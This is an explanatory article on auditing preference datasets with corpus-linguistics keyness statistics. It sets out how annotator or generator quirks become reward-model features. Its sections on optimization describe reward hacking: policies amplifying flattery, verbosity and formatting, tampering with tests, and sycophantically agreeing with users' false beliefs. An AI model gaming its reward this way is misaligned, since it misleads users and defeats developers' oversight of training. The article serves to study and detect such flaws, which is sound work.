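# Auditing preference datasets for spurious features with keyness methods from corpus linguistics

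## Preference data and how a surface feature becomes a training signal

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt to a language model and two responses, a chosen one that was labeled as better and a rejected one. Developers train on this data late in a model's development, once the model can write fluent text, to make its answers more helpful and to teach it what to decline.

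A preference label records which response an annotator chose, but not why. If the annotator picked a response because it was correct, but it was also longer and opened with a compliment, the pair is equally consistent with all three explanations. Over many thousands of pairs, a model can learn any property that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, have long used statistics called keyness measures to find the words and patterns that distinguish one collection from another. These measures offer an easy way to look for such properties directly in preference data.

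### Who or what supplies the label

In the older datasets, people supply the preference labels. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, consists of conversations with two candidate final turns, and annotators judged which turn was more helpful and less harmful. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes both HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences, which pairs replies that people wrote on Reddit and treats the one with more upvotes as chosen. These labels are looser because Reddit voters have no annotation guidelines and can upvote a joke as easily as an explanation.

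For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent judgements per sample from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators. The scale ran from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and they dropped samples on which even the three closest judgements were far apart. Some earlier datasets, including UltraFeedback, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it.

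Some preference data is labeled without a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a set of pairs in which every chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and every rejected response came from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, on the reasoning that the larger model is better overall. Any habit that distinguishes the two models therefore correlates with the label. Olmo 3's developers also filtered the chosen responses, but not the rejected ones, for signs of another model's identity, so the filter itself creates another difference that word counts could detect.

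Even careful human labels are judgements rather than facts. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

### From pairs to a score

A reward model is a network that learns from the pairs to give any single response a score, which then stands in for human preference. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that response A beats response B the logistic function of the difference of their scores:

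P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "logistic regression on reward differences". Anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out, so the model learns only from how the two responses differ.

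Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy on the same pairs without a separate reward model. DPO replaces each score with a multiple of the log ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, then fits the same logistic function to the difference between the two responses' values.

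### A small example

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 preference pairs, the feature being studied is a compliment to the user in the opening sentence, which makes no answer better. In 600 pairs, both responses have the feature or neither does. The other 400 are discordant pairs, in which exactly one response has it. Annotators chose the response with the compliment in 240 of the discordant pairs and the one without it in 160.

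Suppose a reward model scores responses only on the compliment, giving w to a response that has one and 0 to a response that doesn't. In the 600 pairs the score difference is zero whatever w is, so they have no effect on the fit. The 400 discordant pairs fit best when σ(w) = 240/400, which gives w = ln(240/160), so a compliment raises a response's reward by about 0.41.

Imbalances in real data can be of this size. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The one-number model above would give these features weights of 0.64 and 0.18.

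A real reward model has many more features available, and how much weight the compliment keeps depends on what else predicts the label. The property that should predict the label can be the hardest to detect in the text. In mathematics, checking an answer takes symbolic work, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley–Terry model relies instead on how detailed the solution looks.

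Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out a general version for DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, using a simplified policy whose scores are weighted sums of features. At the start of training, each feature's weight changes in proportion to the feature's average value in chosen responses minus its average in rejected ones. For the compliment, that difference is (240 − 160)/1,000, or 0.08, so its weight starts to grow at the first step. Anyone can calculate this difference between two frequencies without a model, which is probably the best theoretical reason to expect word counts to be useful.

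The same analysis implies that a feature can gain weight even if it is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, as long as its differences within pairs correlate with differences in something that does matter. A plain comparison of frequencies would miss such a feature.

### From a mild preference to reward hacking

Optimization exaggerates what the reward model has learned. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known ideal solution to the policy's training problem, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(k·r) and then rescales, where r is the response's reward and k is the strength of optimization. In the example, each unit of k multiplies the odds of a compliment by 1.5. If the starting model compliments the user in 20% of its responses, the rate rises to 27% at k = 1, 65% at k = 5 and 94% at k = 10.

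Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With four samples, 59% of the winning responses contain a compliment. With sixteen, 97% do, even though annotators preferred the compliment only three times in five. Any positive value of w would give the same percentages.

This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward score by exploiting its flaws without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, classifies verbosity, flattery and formatting tricks as "feature-level exploitation". It also covers policies that tamper with the tests meant to check their work, but counting words in preference data is little help with that kind of hacking.

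*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization more narrowly, as the regime in which increasing the measured reward decreases the true reward. Empty compliments would meet this definition once they replace something useful, such as a correction of the user's mistake.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, other reward models (most of them much smaller) were trained on those labels, and the policy was optimized against the trained models' scores. As optimization continued, the large model's score for the policy's outputs first rose and then fell. Under best-of-N, this score followed R = d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the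 Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that DPO-style training without a reward model also produces an inverted U.

More preference data made the decline milder in that experiment, but a larger dataset would not remove the preference for compliments. Gao and colleagues took their labels straight from the standard that defined true reward, so the labels contained no preference that the standard lacked. Another million pairs from the annotators who like compliments, however, would show the same 60–40 split. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that reliance on such a feature comes from the distribution that the pairs are drawn from, and that further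 pairs from the same distribution do not remove it.

### What makes a feature spurious

A spurious feature is a property of responses that correlates with the preference label but is not what the label was meant to measure. The second condition requires a judgement about the label's purpose, which no statistic can supply. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), who present *UNMASK*, a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, define a spurious correlation as any attribute that shifts the probability of a label. Taken literally, this definition would count even correctness as spurious whenever it affects which response is preferred.

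Moya and colleagues set a stricter condition. In their model, changing a spurious feature does not change human preferences if everything that bears on quality is held fixed. This condition is cleaner, but it does not fit an annotator who likes compliments. Moya and colleagues seem aware of this, and add that they call such features spurious because the correlation should not determine what the policy does, not because annotators are immune to them.

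A feature's purpose also varies with the prompt. Numbered steps belong in a recipe but look odd in a letter of condolence. Sometimes a feature distinguishes chosen from rejected answers without reflecting anyone's taste. Wang and colleagues point out in their account of HelpSteer3 that in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the chosen answers to mathematics prompts put the result in a typeset box, while the rejected ones gave it after the words "# Answer". A reward model that picks up such a cue makes no statistical error. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which studies reward models trained on Skywork data, describes surface cues in that data that "genuinely predict the chosen response".

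### Association, reliance and exploitation

Showing that a word causes reward hacking takes more evidence than showing that it is more common in chosen responses, because association, reliance and exploitation are separate claims that each need their own evidence. *Association* means that the feature is correlated with the label in the data, and the count of 240 against 160 is evidence of it. *Reliance* means that a trained model's scores depend on the feature, so that adding a compliment and changing nothing else would raise the score. *Exploitation* means that a policy produces the feature more often because the reward favours it.

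A feature can be associated with a label without a classifier relying on it. MNLI is a large dataset for training classifiers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava observe that this does not show whether a classifier trained on MNLI uses the word. When they edited features out of the text and checked how the predictions changed, they confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of ten candidate features, but confirmed only six for its close relative RoBERTa. Both had learned from the same data, so counting features in that data could not have revealed the difference.

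Responses with a given feature can win most comparisons and still receive a lower reward on average than responses without it. Shapira and colleagues show that even when annotators usually prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief, the fitted reward can still be higher on average for responses that correct the belief, if a few corrections win overwhelmingly.

To exploit the feature, the policy must also produce it at least occasionally, since reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero, and the reward must favour it among the responses the policy actually writes. Shapira and colleagues tested the link from reward to behaviour on prompts in which a user states a mistaken belief. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, public reward models scored agreeing responses above correcting ones on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the policy agree more often on those prompts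 and less often on the rest. In DPO, a single network carries the implicit reward and writes the responses, so reward and behaviour are harder to separate in practice, but how the network ranks two given texts and what it writes are still different things to measure.

### Keyness, and the question

Keyness is the degree to which a word or pattern is more typical of one corpus, or body of text, than of another. A linguist usually compares a target corpus, the texts of interest, with a reference corpus, often much larger, that represents ordinary usage. Software counts the words in both and lists those that are unusually frequent in the target compared with the reference. If the target were newspaper reports of a strike and the reference were newspaper text in general, *union* and *picket* would presumably rank near the top. The list might also include a pronoun or preposition that no reader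 would have noticed, which is useful in an audit, where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

In preference data, the chosen responses serve as the target corpus and the rejected responses as the reference corpus. Both sets answer the same prompts, so most differences in topic should cancel out. The remaining words can be ranked by statistics such as G2 and the log ratio, but the ranking can only suggest which words are associated with chosen or rejected responses.

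Model-based methods aim to predict what a model will learn from a preference dataset, whereas keyness describes only the text. The interpretability company Goodfire runs the dataset through a language model before training on it and examines which of the model's internal concepts the data would strengthen or weaken. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports an R² of 0.9 between these predictions and what DPO then taught the model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its main test case was a dataset of about 260,000 pairs. But keyness needs no access to a model's internals, and it returns words that anyone can look up in the responses. Can keyness find the features that matter in a preference dataset, and does it predict reward hacking as well as model-based methods do?

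## Building the two corpora and deciding what to count

Keyness analysis requires two corpora and a list of things to count in them. The auditor chooses both before calculating any statistic, and a poor choice can put a word at the top of the keyness ranking for reasons unrelated to what annotators like.

### From dataset to corpora

For each pair of responses, the auditor needs an identifier for the prompt, the names of the models that wrote the responses and, where possible, the prompt type and an identifier for the annotator. The model names matter most, because datasets pair models in very different ways. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these arrangements. A single model with 52 billion parameters wrote most of the responses in HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback samples four of 17 models for each prompt. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses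 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B wrote the rejected ones.

The auditor keeps each response as a separate text, labelled with its pair number, in either the chosen or the rejected corpus. This makes it possible to count how many responses contain a word as well as how often the word occurs. The corpora include only text that differs within the pair. HH-RLHF, for example, repeats the whole conversation in both records, and including the earlier turns would add the same words to both corpora and dilute every difference between them.

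The next step is to remove duplicates. Four responses to one prompt can form six pairs, with each response in three of them. If the best response contains an unusual word, that word enters the chosen corpus three times from one piece of writing. Keeping one pair per prompt solves this but discards some data. Near-copies, such as prompts that differ only in a name, are harder to find and usually require a search for long runs of shared words.

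The auditor then divides the prompts at random into a discovery set and a held-out set, keeping all pairs for a prompt together. If the pairs were split individually, pairs for the same prompt could end up in both sets, and a word specific to that prompt could appear to be confirmed by the held-out set. The held-out set is needed because an audit compares thousands of words, and some will differ in frequency by chance. *In Search of Meaning* (El-Haj, Rayson and colleagues, 2019), a review of text analysis in accounting and finance, gives the equivalent rule for machine learning, that text used for training should not be used for evaluation. In an audit, the rule also applies to word lists and cut-offs, so the auditor fixes them using the discovery set and then uses the held-out set only once.

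### Why the rejected responses are the better reference

Comparing the chosen responses with a large sample of general English, such as the 100-million-word British National Corpus, would probably pick out the features of chatbot prose, such as bullet points and offers of further help. The rejected responses have most of those features too. A help page for the keyword software WordSmith, *thinking about keyness*, uses an apple to illustrate the problem. Compared with cars and carpets, an apple stands out for being sweet and easy to bite, but you have to compare it with other apples to see that it is sweeter than most.

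*The Influence of the Benchmark Corpus on Keyword Analysis* (Pojanapunya and Watson Todd, 2021) reviews five earlier studies and concludes that the size of the reference corpus has little effect on the keywords, while its genre and period have some. In one of these studies, Geluso and Hirch compared applied linguistics papers with three reference corpora. A very similar corpus produced keywords specific to the papers' content, such as technical terms and researchers' names, whereas newspapers and fiction produced keywords that reflected general features of academic writing.

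Earlier keyword studies have also compared closely related texts. In *Analysing keyword lists*, Rayson and Potts describe a study that compared the written and spoken words of people with breast cancer to those of people with prostate cancer, because a general corpus might have obscured the differences between the groups. In another study, Jonathan Culpeper compared each main character in *Romeo and Juliet* to the other characters, so that the keywords would reflect the character rather than Elizabethan drama in general.

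According to WordSmith's help page, however, the choice of reference corpus usually makes little difference if the significance threshold is strict, and one of the studies that Pojanapunya and Watson Todd review found a common core of keywords for *Romeo and Juliet* against three different references. The choice probably matters more for two answers to the same prompt, because they share most of their subject matter, while a play has names and themes that set it apart from almost any other text.

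Preference data gives another reason to use the rejected responses as the reference corpus. *Keyword Analysis* (Cvrček, 2026) treats the reference corpus as a stand-in for what a reader expects, against which some words are surprising. A preference dataset needs no stand-in, because the annotator read the rejected response beside the chosen one. The drawback is that the comparison hides habits common to both corpora. If nearly every response flatters the user, the comparison will not reveal the flattery, though in that case the label also carries little information about it.

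### The units

Keyness works on anything software can count, and the table lists the units most useful for preference data. Markdown is the set of plain-text marks that produce formatting, such as asterisks for bold. Hedges are words that soften a claim, and boosters are words that strengthen one.

| Unit | Example | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | *certainly*, *you*, *but* | Habits that nobody thought to look for | Merges all senses of a word |
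| Lemmas (dictionary forms) with part of speech | *cost* as a noun, *cost* as a verb | Words whose separate forms are rare | Hides tense and number |
| N-grams (runs of *n* words) | *it is important to note* | Stock phrases and refusals | Long runs are rare |
| Punctuation and markdown | exclamation marks, bold, headers | Layout and tone | Many word-counting tools delete it |
| Opening phrases | *Great question* | Praise, greetings, early refusals | Often a habit of one model |
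| Word lists | hedges, boosters, apologies, praise | An attitude spread over many words | False hits and omissions |

Plain word forms are the best place to start. Most keyword studies use them, and Cvrček notes that part-of-speech information has added little in studies of English, although it matters more in Slavic languages. Lists of words are also useful because they combine the counts of words too rare to stand out alone. Culpeper grouped words by meaning, and Rayson and Potts report that only five of the 77 items in Romeo's key categories had also appeared as keywords.

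Deleting stop words (very common words such as *the* and *of*) and stripping out formatting would damage an audit, although many text-processing programs begin this way and it is sensible for a search engine. Standard stop lists tend to include *you*, *not*, *but* and *if*, which responses use to address the user, contradict them or attach a condition.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) show how much information the usual clean-up removes. They gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 and trained classifiers to identify which model had written each response. Their best classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they replaced all the text with placeholders and left only the markdown, accuracy was still 73.1%. When they instead removed special characters and shuffled the words, it was 88.9%, so most of the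 signal was in which words the models used. Claude, for example, used the stop words *the*, *and*, *to* and *of* much less often than the other four models.

### How a word list misfires

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes counting hedges per 100 tokens with a list published by the linguist Ken Hyland, plus some additions. Hyland worked mainly on academic writing, where *may* nearly always marks a possibility, but in a chatbot's answer it has other uses. "The symptoms may return" is a hedge, while "You may bring one bag on board" gives permission and expresses no uncertainty. A search for *may* counts both, and it also counts "The deadline is 4 May" if the software ignores capital letters. A part-of-speech tagger can remove the month, but it gives the other two uses the same tag because both are modal verbs.

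Word lists also work poorly outside the subject they were built for. El-Haj and colleagues cite a finding that almost three-quarters of the words on a general-purpose negative list are not normally negative in finance. They also note that a simple count would treat "net loss decreased" as bad news. Similarly, a praise list would count "not a great idea" as praise, and a booster list would count the *Certainly!* that some models use to open an answer, whether or not the answer is confident.

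A word list that produces false hits at the same rate in both corpora blurs a real difference, but one that produces them at different rates can create a difference that does not exist. Suppose a hedge list finds 1,000 hits in the chosen responses and 800 in a rejected corpus of the same size. The auditor reads a sample of hits from each and judges that 60% of the chosen hits and 75% of the rejected hits are real hedges. Both corpora then contain about 600 hedges. The chosen responses appeared to hedge more because more of them discuss what is allowed, using words like "may" to express permission.

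The sample should therefore come from both corpora, and the reader should not know which corpus each example came from. A second reader helps show whether the category is clear enough to count. For features that involve categories, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk require a Cohen's kappa above 0.6, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They also exclude any validating phrase with *if*, *but*, *however* or *although* within three words. Their paper is a plan for an audit and has no results yet, so how well these rules work is unknown.

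### Generator identity

If models are this easy to tell apart, comparing chosen with rejected responses can partly amount to comparing the models' writing styles. Suppose model A gives better answers than model B and wins 70% of their comparisons. A also opens half its responses with *Certainly*, while B does so in 5%, and annotators do not care about the word. *Certainly* will then open 36.5% of chosen responses and 18.5% of rejected ones. It would rank highly by keyness only because the model that gives better answers uses it more often.

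*More is Less* found signs that models can learn such differences in training. The experiments used DPO to train six models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on response pairs for 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. In another, the model wrote both, and a reward model selected the better and the worse. A linear classifier separated chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly in the GPT-4o version, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. All six models were less safe after training on the GPT-4o pairs than after training on their own responses. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave fully harmful answers to 56% of test prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 16% after training on its own responses.

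The obvious surface features did not explain the problem. In a similar dataset, where the chosen responses came from the original data, the rate of harmful answers was 51%. It was 49% after the team matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting debris and 53% after they matched the responses for relevance. A keyness table would have ranked the debris, which included stray speaker labels, at the top. Wang and colleagues infer that the models learned other superficial cues, but did not identify them.

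### The emotion-description audit

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how well preference labels can be predicted from which model wrote each description in *Style over Substance*. They audited EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which annotators watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. In the larger version, seven models wrote the descriptions, and every pair came from two different models. Without ties, this version has 1,625 pairs, each labeled by one annotator.

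The researchers trained language models with 7 billion parameters as judges to predict the annotator's choice. Some judges received only the descriptions, and others also received video frames and sound. For comparison, the researchers fitted "content-blind" probes, which are logistic regressions that used only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. The scores below are weighted F1, on which random guessing gets about 50 and perfect prediction gets 100.

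| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Similar lengths (310) | Usual winner lost (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge, text, video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

Knowing which model wrote each description was almost as useful as reading the descriptions and watching the clip. The judges did not receive the models' names, but a classifier identified the source model from the prose with 99.5% accuracy, where chance was 14.3%. The classifier used TF-IDF, which gives most weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. The models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Length does not explain that range, since the wordiest model won only 63% of its comparisons.

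The last column of the table covers pairs in which the annotator preferred the description from the model that usually does worse. A judge that checked the descriptions against the video should do about as well on these pairs as on any others. The trained judges chose the description from the model that usually does better in 63 to 80% of these pairs. One judge that had not been given EmoPrefer's labels did the same in 64% of them, which suggests that its preferences in prose matched the annotators'.

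Yang and colleagues also trained a text-only judge with a separate score for content, and penalised any correlation between that score and either length or the generators' win rates. The content score reached only 50.5 on the full set, but they warn that the penalty may also have removed real signs of quality that correlate with style. They do not conclude that annotators choose by style. The model with the 79% win rate may simply describe emotions more accurately, and these labels are not enough to tell whether annotators preferred it for its accuracy or its style.

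### Separating the writer from the preference

The remedy is to count within strata, meaning groups of pairs that share a possible confounder. The first confounder to stratify by is the generator pair. A still wins 70% of the A-against-B comparisons, so *Certainly* still looks like a winning word within that stratum. The auditor therefore also has to sample or weight the pairs so that A wins half. In the example, *Certainly* then appears in 27.5% of both corpora and drops off the list. Yang and colleagues recommend the same balance to people who build datasets.

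Balancing is impossible if one model always wins. In orca_dpo_pairs, LLaMA-13B has no wins to weight up, and the Olmo 3 pairs that compare a large Qwen model with a small one have the same problem. Balanced counts are better evidence of what annotators reward, but the unbalanced counts are still worth keeping because they show what a policy could learn from the data. DPO trains on the unbalanced data, so the policy may well learn to say *Certainly*.

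Prompt type is the second stratum. The phrase *I cannot* may be typical of chosen responses to dangerous requests and of rejected responses to harmless ones. If both prompt types are pooled, the two tendencies could cancel out and hide a strong feature.

The third is the annotator. Rayson and Potts note that the cancer study did not link posts to their writers, so a few prolific people could have produced what looked like a general pattern. One annotator who prefers bullet points could do the same to a preference dataset. Annotators who share an employer and working conditions may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real correlation. Public datasets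 often omit annotator identifiers, in which case timestamps can at least show whether a preference drifts over time.

Crossing all three variables quickly leaves too few pairs in each group. Seven generators make 21 possible pairings, so even EmoPrefer's 1,625 pairs would average only about 77 per pairing. Stratifying by one variable at a time and checking whether a word's association keeps the same direction in most of the groups is usually more practical.

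### Where in the response to count

Position matters as well as frequency. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the opening portion of each response in three preference datasets. With the Skywork data, RewardBench accuracy was 75.9% for both full responses and first halves, 76.4% for the first 40% and 69.9% for the first quarter. On UltraFeedback's own labels, average accuracy was 88% for both full responses and first halves, and still 70.5% for the first tenth. DPO on first halves produced about the same win rate as DPO on full responses. In a separate comparison, a DPO-trained model and its starting point differed most in the first tokens they generated.

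Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the distinguishing signal comes early in the response. Their results fit that, but they did not train a model on the second halves alone, which might also have done well. Each cut also kept a fixed share of the response, so a response twice as long as its rival stayed twice as long, and any preference for length survived. The Skywork average also combines changes that partly offset each other. With first halves, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%.

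An audit should therefore count the opening of each response separately from the rest. A fixed window, such as the first 20 words, works better than a percentage because it takes the same amount of text from every response except very short ones. A word's meaning can also depend on its position. *Sorry* in the first few words is probably an apology or the start of a refusal, but 200 words into a draft email it is part of what the user asked for. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a finer measure, the position of the first validating sentence as a fraction of the response's length.

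Models are also easy to recognise from their openings. Sun and colleagues could identify the source model about half the time from a single token, so an auditor should run the generator-identity check on a key opening phrase before treating it as a preference. The closing sentence also needs its own count, because offers of further help often appear there and a window on the first 20 words would miss them.

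## The keyness measures and how to compute them

Every keyness measure starts from the same table, which lists how often a word or phrase occurs in the chosen responses and in the rejected ones, and how many other words each corpus contains.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | a | b | a + b |
| All other words | c | d | c + d |
| Corpus size | n₁ | n₂ | N |

An invented dataset of 10,000 preference pairs illustrates how the measures behave. Its chosen responses contain 2.4 million tokens (running words) and its rejected responses 2.0 million, so chosen responses average 240 tokens and rejected ones 200. A phrase of praise occurs once in each of 900 chosen responses and 700 rejected ones. If the phrase counts as a single token, a is 900 and b is 700.

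### G2 and the log ratio

G2, also called log-likelihood, measures how far the four counts depart from what they would be if both corpora used the word at the same rate. Under that assumption, the expected count E for each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by N. G2 adds one term per cell:

G2 = 2 × [a ln(a/Eₐ) + b ln(b/E_b) + c ln(c/E_c) + d ln(d/E_d)]

A cell with a count of zero adds nothing to G2. For the praise phrase, Eₐ is about 872.7, E_b is about 727.3, and G2 comes to 1.9. The formula never gives a negative result, so *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis* (Gries, 2021) suggests adding a minus sign when a is below Eₐ. Words typical of the rejected responses then sort to the bottom of the list.

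Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, derived G2 from a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of the observed counts when both corpora share one best-fitting rate, and the denominator is their probability when each corpus has its own. G2 is −2 times the natural logarithm of this ratio. If the true rates are equal and every token is an independent draw, G2 exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time and 10.83 only 0.1% of the time. The praise phrase's G2 of 1.9 is well within the range expected by chance.

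Dunning wanted a test that works for rare words, because words rarer than one in 50,000 make up 20 to 30% of ordinary newswire text. Older tests assume that counts follow a bell curve. For a word expected 0.01 times in a 100-word text, the real probability of at least one occurrence is about 1%, but the bell curve gives about 3 in 10²³, so almost any occurrence of a rare word looks highly significant. *Comparing Corpora using Frequency Profiling* (Rayson and Garside, 2000) used log-likelihood to compare whole corpora, and it became the default measure. *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) surveyed 47 articles with a keyness analysis and found that about 80% used log-likelihood.

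G2 measures evidence for a difference, whereas the log ratio measures its size:

log ratio = log₂[(a/n₁) / (b/n₂)]

The praise phrase occurs 375 times per million tokens in the chosen responses and 350 times in the rejected ones, which gives a log ratio of 0.10. The linguist Andrew Hardie proposed this measure for keywords. According to *Log Ratio*, an introduction from CASS, a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, zero means equal rates, and each further point doubles the ratio between them. The log ratio can't be computed if the word never occurs in the rejected responses. Hardie replaces the zero with 0.5 in that case, but Evert, in *Measuring Keyness*, finds no mathematical justification for doing so.

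### Common words and rare words

Three more invented words from the same dataset show how differently the two measures rank a list.

| Word | Count in chosen | Count in rejected | G2 | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | 124,800 | 100,000 | 90 | 0.06 |
| *certainly* | 600 | 250 | 92 | 1.00 |
| *heron* | 8 | 0 | 9.7 | 3.74 (with 0.5 for zero) |

A 4% difference in *the* scores nearly as high on G2 as a doubling of *certainly*. The top word by log ratio is *heron*, which might come from a single answer about birds.

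G2 favours common words because more occurrences give stronger evidence of a difference. For two corpora of equal size and a word that makes up a small part of both, G2 is roughly (a − b)²/(a + b), where a and b are the word's counts in each corpus. A word ten times as common as another, with the same proportional difference, therefore has ten times the G2. Duplicating the whole dataset would double every G2 but leave every log ratio unchanged.

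The log ratio favours rare words because its random error is largest for them. The standard error is about 1.44 × √(1/a + 1/b), which is 0.9 for a word that occurs five times in each corpus and 0.03 for one that occurs 5,000 times in each. Among several thousand rare words that are really equally common in both corpora, dozens will seem at least four times as common in one of them, and a ranking by effect size puts them first. Adam Kilgarriff makes the same point in *Simple maths for keywords*. A tenfold difference would be very surprising between rates of 10,000 and 1,000 per million, so a list sorted by simple ratios consists of rarer words.

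In real corpora, the two rankings can overlap very little. In *Keyness*, Gabrielatos and Marchi (2011) compared three British broadsheets from 1993 with the same papers from 2005, a total of 252 million words. *The* had the second-highest G2, more than 32,000, although its frequency differed by only 9.7%. Only three of the top 100 words by G2 were also in the top 100 by percentage difference, which ranks words in the same order as the log ratio. In a smaller comparison of about seven million words, the two top-100 lists shared 38 words. Gabrielatos and Marchi conclude that keyness should mean effect size, and that only words with statistically significant differences should be included.

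That combination is common, but it only partly solves the problem. Evert reports that adding a significance filter hardly reduces the log ratio's bias towards rare words. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) point out in *Fightin' Words* that a minimum frequency has a similar weakness. It removes the rarest words, but the list then fills up with words just above the minimum, which have the next-largest random errors.

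### Shrinking uncertain differences

Monroe and colleagues wanted to find the words that divided Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion. The difference in proportions gave them *to* and *the*. The ratio of odds gave them oddities, such as *April*, for which the Republican odds were 7.4 times the Democratic ones. The corresponding figure for *baby* and its variants was only 5.4. Their solution adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both sides, in line with how common the word is in some background text, and then divides the difference by its standard error:

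δ = ln[(a + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − b − α)]

z = δ / √[1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)]

Here α₀ is the total number of imaginary tokens and α is the number assigned to the word. If a word makes up 0.1% of the background text and α₀ is 100,000, then α is 100. Statisticians call this an informative Dirichlet prior. It pulls each word's estimated difference towards zero, so the real counts have to outweigh the imaginary ones before the word scores highly. When Monroe and colleagues took the prior from Senate speeches on all topics, *the*, *you*, *not*, *of* and *be* dropped out of the Republican top 20, and words such as *alive*, *infant* and *brutal* replaced them.

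In the invented dataset, with α₀ at 100,000 and the background rates taken from the two corpora combined, *heron* has a large δ of 3.6 but a z of only 1.5. The prior has much less effect on *the*, which still has a z of 9.5, slightly above *certainly* at 9.0. In the Senate study, *the* was common in the background text and *infant* was rare, so the prior gave *the* far more imaginary occurrences relative to its real ones. A background that resembles the corpora shrinks every word's score by about the same proportion and leaves the order of the common words almost unchanged. The natural background for preference data is other chatbot responses, which would probably resemble both corpora closely. In an audit, the method therefore protects well against rare words, but less well against function words than the Senate results suggest.

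### Tens of thousands of comparisons

An audit that includes phrases as well as single words can easily have 50,000 candidates. Even if none of them were related to the label, about 2,500 would pass a test at the 5% level and about 50 would pass at 0.1%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of candidates, m. With 50,000 candidates, 0.05 becomes one in a million, and the G2 needed to pass rises from 3.84 to 23.9.

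The number m must include everything the auditor tested, even words that turned out to be uninteresting. The auditor can legitimately reduce m by setting a minimum for the combined count a + b before testing, because that count contains no information about which corpus uses a word more. With equal-sized corpora and a significance threshold of one in a million, a word needs at least 21 occurrences to pass, even if all of them are in the chosen responses. Rarer words can't pass, so dropping them loses nothing, and it can shorten the list a great deal because most distinct words in any corpus are rare.

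The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false keyword. An auditor who plans to read examples of every keyword may be willing to accept a few false ones and can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false keywords in the list.

Evert's conservative log ratio, LRC, builds the correction into the effect size. The calculation has three steps:

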